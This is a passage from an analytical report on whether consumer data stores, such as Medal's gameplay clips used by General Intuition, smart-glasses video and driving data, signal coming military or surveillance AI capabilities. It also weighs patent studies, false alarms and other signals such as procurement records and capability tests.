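- Does it record actions or positions at the same moment? These suggest which ability a model could learn.
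- How fast does the store grow? Volume alone says little. On the learning curve for camera positioning, doubling the data cuts the error by only about 12%, so growth into new kinds of situation matters more.
- Who owns it? The answer includes sister companies, licensees and anyone who might buy the business.
- Who else would buy the result? This means buyers of the finished model. Nick Waters of Bellingcat put the question to Niantic in November 2024, 13 months before the company announced its defence partnership.

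### General Intuition and Medal

General Intuition, a New York company, is a good current test case. It has raised more than $650 million to build models from data from a single consumer product. Coverage of its funding rounds mentions no defence customer.

Medal is a free service on which gamers capture and share short clips of their play. OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal in late 2024 to get its data, according to The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents*. Medal's founder, Pim de Witte, refused, and General Intuition launched in October 2025 with $133.7 million. In June 2026 it announced a further $320 million at a $2.3 billion valuation, from a round that had closed in January. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that it raised another $220 million in September at a $6.2 billion valuation.

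GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, based on an interview with de Witte, says General Intuition and Medal operate under a shared parent company. Many press accounts instead call General Intuition a spin-out of Medal. With a shared parent, players' clips can go into training without leaving the group, much as Everalbum trained on its own app's photographs. Players can opt out, which Medal says removes all their past data.

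The clips show what the player saw, whereas videos on YouTube or Twitch usually show a spectator's view. They also come with a record of the player's actions. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) states that the labels capture exactly which button a player presses and when, but Medal tells its users that the labels are descriptions such as "Player moved forward" and "not raw key presses". Both could be partly right. Medal lists controller overlays (on-screen pictures of the buttons) among its sources, so software could translate presses into named actions before storing them. That would protect the privacy of players who type messages during a game. It would also make training easier, since the same key does different things in different games, but it might lose the fine timing needed to steer a robot.

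Medal's collection of gameplay clips is growing fast. SiliconANGLE's *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M* (2026) gives about 2 billion clips a year from more than 10 million monthly users. By September, Medal was on track for 3 billion from more than 17 million, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). If a clip lasts 20 seconds on average, 3 billion clips come to about 17 million hours, roughly 400 times as much as the public video NVIDIA's researchers kept for NitroGen. De Witte claims that leading robotics and world models train on less than 1% of the action data available to his company, which is roughly consistent with that estimate. The usable amount is smaller if many clips lack labels or come from players who have opted out.

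### How clips can teach a model to act

General Intuition builds two kinds of model. An action model takes what a player has seen so far and predicts what the player did next. If o_t is the frame on screen at time t and a_t is the player's action, training adjusts the weights to minimise

−Σ log P(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

This makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, given what was on the screen. A world model instead takes the frames so far and the current action and predicts the next frame, P(o_{t+1} | o_1, …, o_t, a_t).

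Both need a record of the player's actions. If the picture swings left, a model that has only the video cannot be sure whether the player turned or an explosion threw the character round. NitroGen solved this by using videos that show the player's controller on screen, but few videos do.

A known weakness of imitation is that a small mistake takes the model into a situation that no player recorded, where it is more likely to make another. Even if mistakes were independent, a model that made the right choice 99% of the time would have only a 37% chance of making 100 right choices in a row. A world model helps because an agent can practise inside it and learn to recover from mistakes. The Next Web describes this as the company's plan, with agents as the product and the world model as their training ground.

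Accidents in the clips are useful for the same reason. De Witte says Medal sees more accidents in simulated driving in a day than happen across the United States. American police record roughly six million crashes a year, or about 16,000 a day, and Medal receives about eight million clips a day, so he would be right if more than about one clip in 500 showed a crash. But a crash in a game has no real consequences, so players take risks that few drivers would take, and a model could learn those too.

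People also tend to share their best moments. When GamesBeat's interviewer asked whether this skews the data towards victories, de Witte called the objection shallow and said his company had many other kinds of data, including action data from games, but he gave no breakdown.

### Transfer to robots, and the stated limits

The signal is useful only if skills learned in games carry over to machines. De Witte told GamesBeat that the company had got its models working on real robots sooner than it expected, but the interview does not identify a robot, a task or a success rate. The notes to his PodRocket episode, *World Models & General Intuition*, describe a route from games to real-world video and then to robotics. The published figures for NitroGen are for games it had not played before. There is much less evidence that skills transfer to robots than that they transfer between games.

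General Intuition has also launched Nerve, a platform that pays people to play games and to operate machines by remote control, both in simulation and in the real world. This suggests the company does not expect game clips to be enough and also needs some recordings of people controlling real robots.

General Intuition's stated limits are mostly about jobs. The company, a public-benefit corporation (one with a declared social purpose), promises not to develop technology that replaces game developers, designers or artists. Neither the June interview nor Medal's explanation to players includes a limit on lethal uses.

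Military uses would require little further technical development. At its launch, General Intuition planned to work first on AI features for games and on autonomous search-and-rescue drones, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A drone that can search a collapsed building using only its camera could also search an occupied one. Costs of War (2025), a research project at Brown University, notes that drone operators carry out strikes with controllers adapted from home game systems, so some of the actions players record resemble those of a military pilot. Costs of War does not mention General Intuition.

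The five questions therefore point clearly to agents that can steer vehicles, drones and robots from a camera view. They show that armed forces would want such agents, but not that the company intends to sell them to the military.

### Smart glasses and cars

The same questions give less clear answers for first-person video from smart glasses and for driving data.

| Question | Medal clips | Smart-glasses video | Driving data |
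|---|---|---|---|
| What does the product record? | Games as the player sees them | What the wearer sees and hears | The road, from cameras on the car |
| Actions or positions too? | Actions | Few direct records of actions, though hands are often in view | Steering, pedals and position |
| Growth | From 2 to 3 billion clips a year | More than 7 million glasses sold in 2025 | Millions of cars |
| Main owner | The parent of Medal and General Intuition | Meta | Carmakers, especially Tesla |
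| Other likely buyers | Makers of robots, cars and drones | Makers of robots and military headsets | Makers of driverless military vehicles |
| Documented military use of the data | None | None | None |

Meta sells most AI glasses. In 2024 it told the technology site TechCrunch that it may train on pictures and video that wearers ask its assistant to analyse, but not on those that stay on their phones. In early 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that contract workers in Kenya were labelling footage from the glasses, some of it intimate. Such video could teach a robot how people handle objects, but it does not directly record grip or force. Ego4D, a public substitute, contains 3,670 hours of first-person video that Facebook and a group of universities collected from 931 volunteers.

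In May 2025 Meta and Anduril, a US weapons company, announced that they would develop headsets for American soldiers. No public evidence connects that project to footage from Meta's consumer glasses.

Driving data is more like Medal's. Tesla's cars can send the company short camera clips with the driver's steering and pedal movements, if the owner agrees to share them. Since 2024 the company's driver-assistance software has used a network that goes straight from video to the controls, and General Intuition's action model learns the same way. De Witte points out that at any moment more people are playing video games with steering wheels than Waymo has cars on the road. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs thousands of driverless taxis, but Tesla's customers drive millions of cars, so game data would compare much less favorably with Tesla's.

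There is no documented use of Tesla owners' recordings in a military vehicle. China's armed forces barred Teslas from some of their sites in 2021, reportedly because they feared the cameras could gather intelligence, a concern about raw data rather than model training. Military vehicles also have to drive off-road, where commuters seldom film. A defence laboratory that wanted ordinary road footage could use BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 clips that Berkeley researchers gathered from users of Nexar, a dashcam app.

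### Papers and patents as early signs

Published research can also be an early sign of coming capabilities. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues measured how often surveillance patents draw on computer-vision papers. They linked more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, the field's leading conference, published from 1990 to 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. In a manual check, over 99% of the links were correct, and the method found 78% of the true links.

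Six researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them, and noted the most specific kind of human data that each one targeted. Of these 200 documents, 136 (68%) targeted human bodies or body parts such as faces, 34 targeted spaces such as homes and streets, and 6 targeted other personal traces. Another 22 did not specify the kind of data, and only 2 dealt only with non-human data.

The researchers then listed words that had signalled surveillance in the documents they read. They tried each word on ten patents and dropped ambiguous words such as "store", which can mean a shop or a computer's memory. A program searched all the patents and counted any containing a listed word as a surveillance patent.

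Surveillance patents cited 50% of the 1990s papers that any patent cited, and 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers they cited rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of the increase came from growth in the field, since patents of all kinds cited 3.5 times as many papers from the 2010s as from the 1990s. The higher share accounts for a factor of about 1.6. At 74% of institutions, in 83% of countries and in 69% of subfields, surveillance patents cited most of the papers that any patent cited.

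The counting rule makes these shares look high. A paper counts if at least one of the patents that cite it contains a listed word. Slightly under half of the patents do, about 11,000 of 23,000. If patents were independent of one another, a paper with two citing patents would have a 73% chance of at least one hit, and a paper with three would have an 86% chance. The 79% is therefore not the share of patents that concern surveillance. The rule does not explain the rise over time, because papers from the 1990s have had longer to be cited by patents.

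Kalluri and colleagues also define surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people, so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians might count. A patent can cite a paper only as background, so "used in" is often too strong. A word search can also easily miss surveillance work, because many documents refer to people as "objects". One paper about classifying objects lists "person" among its classes only in the tiny print of a figure.

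The sociologist Jathan Sadowski, whose commentary Nature Asia quotes in Japanese, thinks the study reveals close ties between academic research and surveillance by armed forces, police and companies. The summary in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* puts more weight on the narrower point that most of the work focuses on detecting humans. That point is better supported, because the keyword counts do not separate military use from commercial use.

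The study gives good evidence that computer vision research as a whole contributes to surveillance, but it cannot predict the next system. Its main finding is that nearly four in five cited papers lead to a surveillance patent, so a paper's appearance on the list is little help in predicting which capability comes next. Kalluri and colleagues put the usual gap between a paper and a published patent at three to four years, and left out papers from 2018 and 2019 for that reason. Many patents never become products, and governments can keep inventions with military value secret.

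### False alarms and misses

Tracking data stores can produce false alarms and can also miss real developments. Google's Street View is a false alarm. It pairs pictures with positions, belongs to one company, and is growing, with 280 billion images so far. Anyone applying the five questions would have flagged it as the likely source of a military positioning system well before Niantic collected its first scan. Google did use it for positioning from 2019, to guide pedestrians in its Maps app, but there is no public evidence of a military product.

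The largest holder of training data may not be the company that sells the resulting capability to governments. Facebook's tagged photographs correctly indicated that accurate face recognition was coming, and DeepFace arrived in 2014. But Facebook did not become a supplier to the police. It shut down its face-recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. Clearview and NTechLab, which had no comparable collections of their own, sold the capability to governments instead.

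Some large data collections produce few new capabilities. The genetic-testing company 23andMe collected DNA from about 15 million customers and tried to use it to develop new drugs. It closed its drug-development business in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

Dual-use capabilities can also appear without any new consumer data, and an observer of consumer apps would have missed the following three examples. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel reported in *Nature* that Swift, an autonomous drone, had beaten three human racing champions after learning mainly in simulation, with a small amount of data from real flights. ByteDance trained Depth Anything 3, the positioning model, on public datasets. Armed forces also collect their own data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system, had gathered two million hours of battlefield video from drones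 since 2022, which developers could use to train targeting models.

Even a method that misses few cases would raise many false alarms, because few data stores lead to a military product. For example, if five of 100 large consumer data stores will lead to one, a method that flags four of those five and a fifth of the other 95 flags 23 stores, and only four of the flags (17%) are right. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result. A flag like that can justify questions to the company or a closer look at its contracts, but it is too weak to justify a ban on collection.

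### Other signals

Other signals appear at different times and miss different things.

| Signal | When it appears | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new data store | Often years before a product | The kind of ability a model could learn | The buyer, and abilities that come from public, simulated or military data |
| Papers and patents | Papers early, patents three to four years later | Methods and claimed uses | Secret work, and whether anyone will build the system |
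| Compute | During training | The scale of a project | Its purpose, and small models |
| Procurement records | Around the time of purchase, sometimes later | A real buyer | Classified purchases |
| Capability tests | After training | What a model can do | Models that nobody submits, and buyers' intentions |

Procurement records are the strongest evidence that an armed force or police agency wants something, but they often come late, as the Bureau of Indian Affairs' notice about Clearview did. Requests for research are more useful because agencies publish them before what they want exists. Such a request, combined with a data store, directly answers the fifth question.

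Compute use can reveal a very large training run, but not what the model is for. De Witte told GamesBeat that General Intuition's models need an order of magnitude or two less data than the largest ones, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Such models may stay below the thresholds that regulators use for chatbots. Large chip purchases would show that General Intuition was training something, but the news that its training data pairs video with actions reveals much more about what its models might be able to do.

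Direct tests are the most reliable evidence of what a model can do, because they measure its abilities. Ever, the owner of a little-known photo app, did well in NIST's face-recognition tests six months before reporters revealed that it had trained on its users' photographs. The tests could not have identified the source of the training data, but they showed that the company had a very capable model. Testers need access to a model, though, and companies have no obligation to submit the ones they build for military work.

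Independent evaluators may soon be able to get access to General Intuition's models. The company has already given access to its first partners in games, simulation and robotics, and Mobilegamer.biz reports that it has opened a waitlist for others. An evaluator could test whether a model trained on players' clips can fly a simulated drone through an unfamiliar building and follow a moving person without GPS. The results would be much better evidence of the model's capabilities than the size of the clip collection, and the evaluator could get them before any military contract became public.
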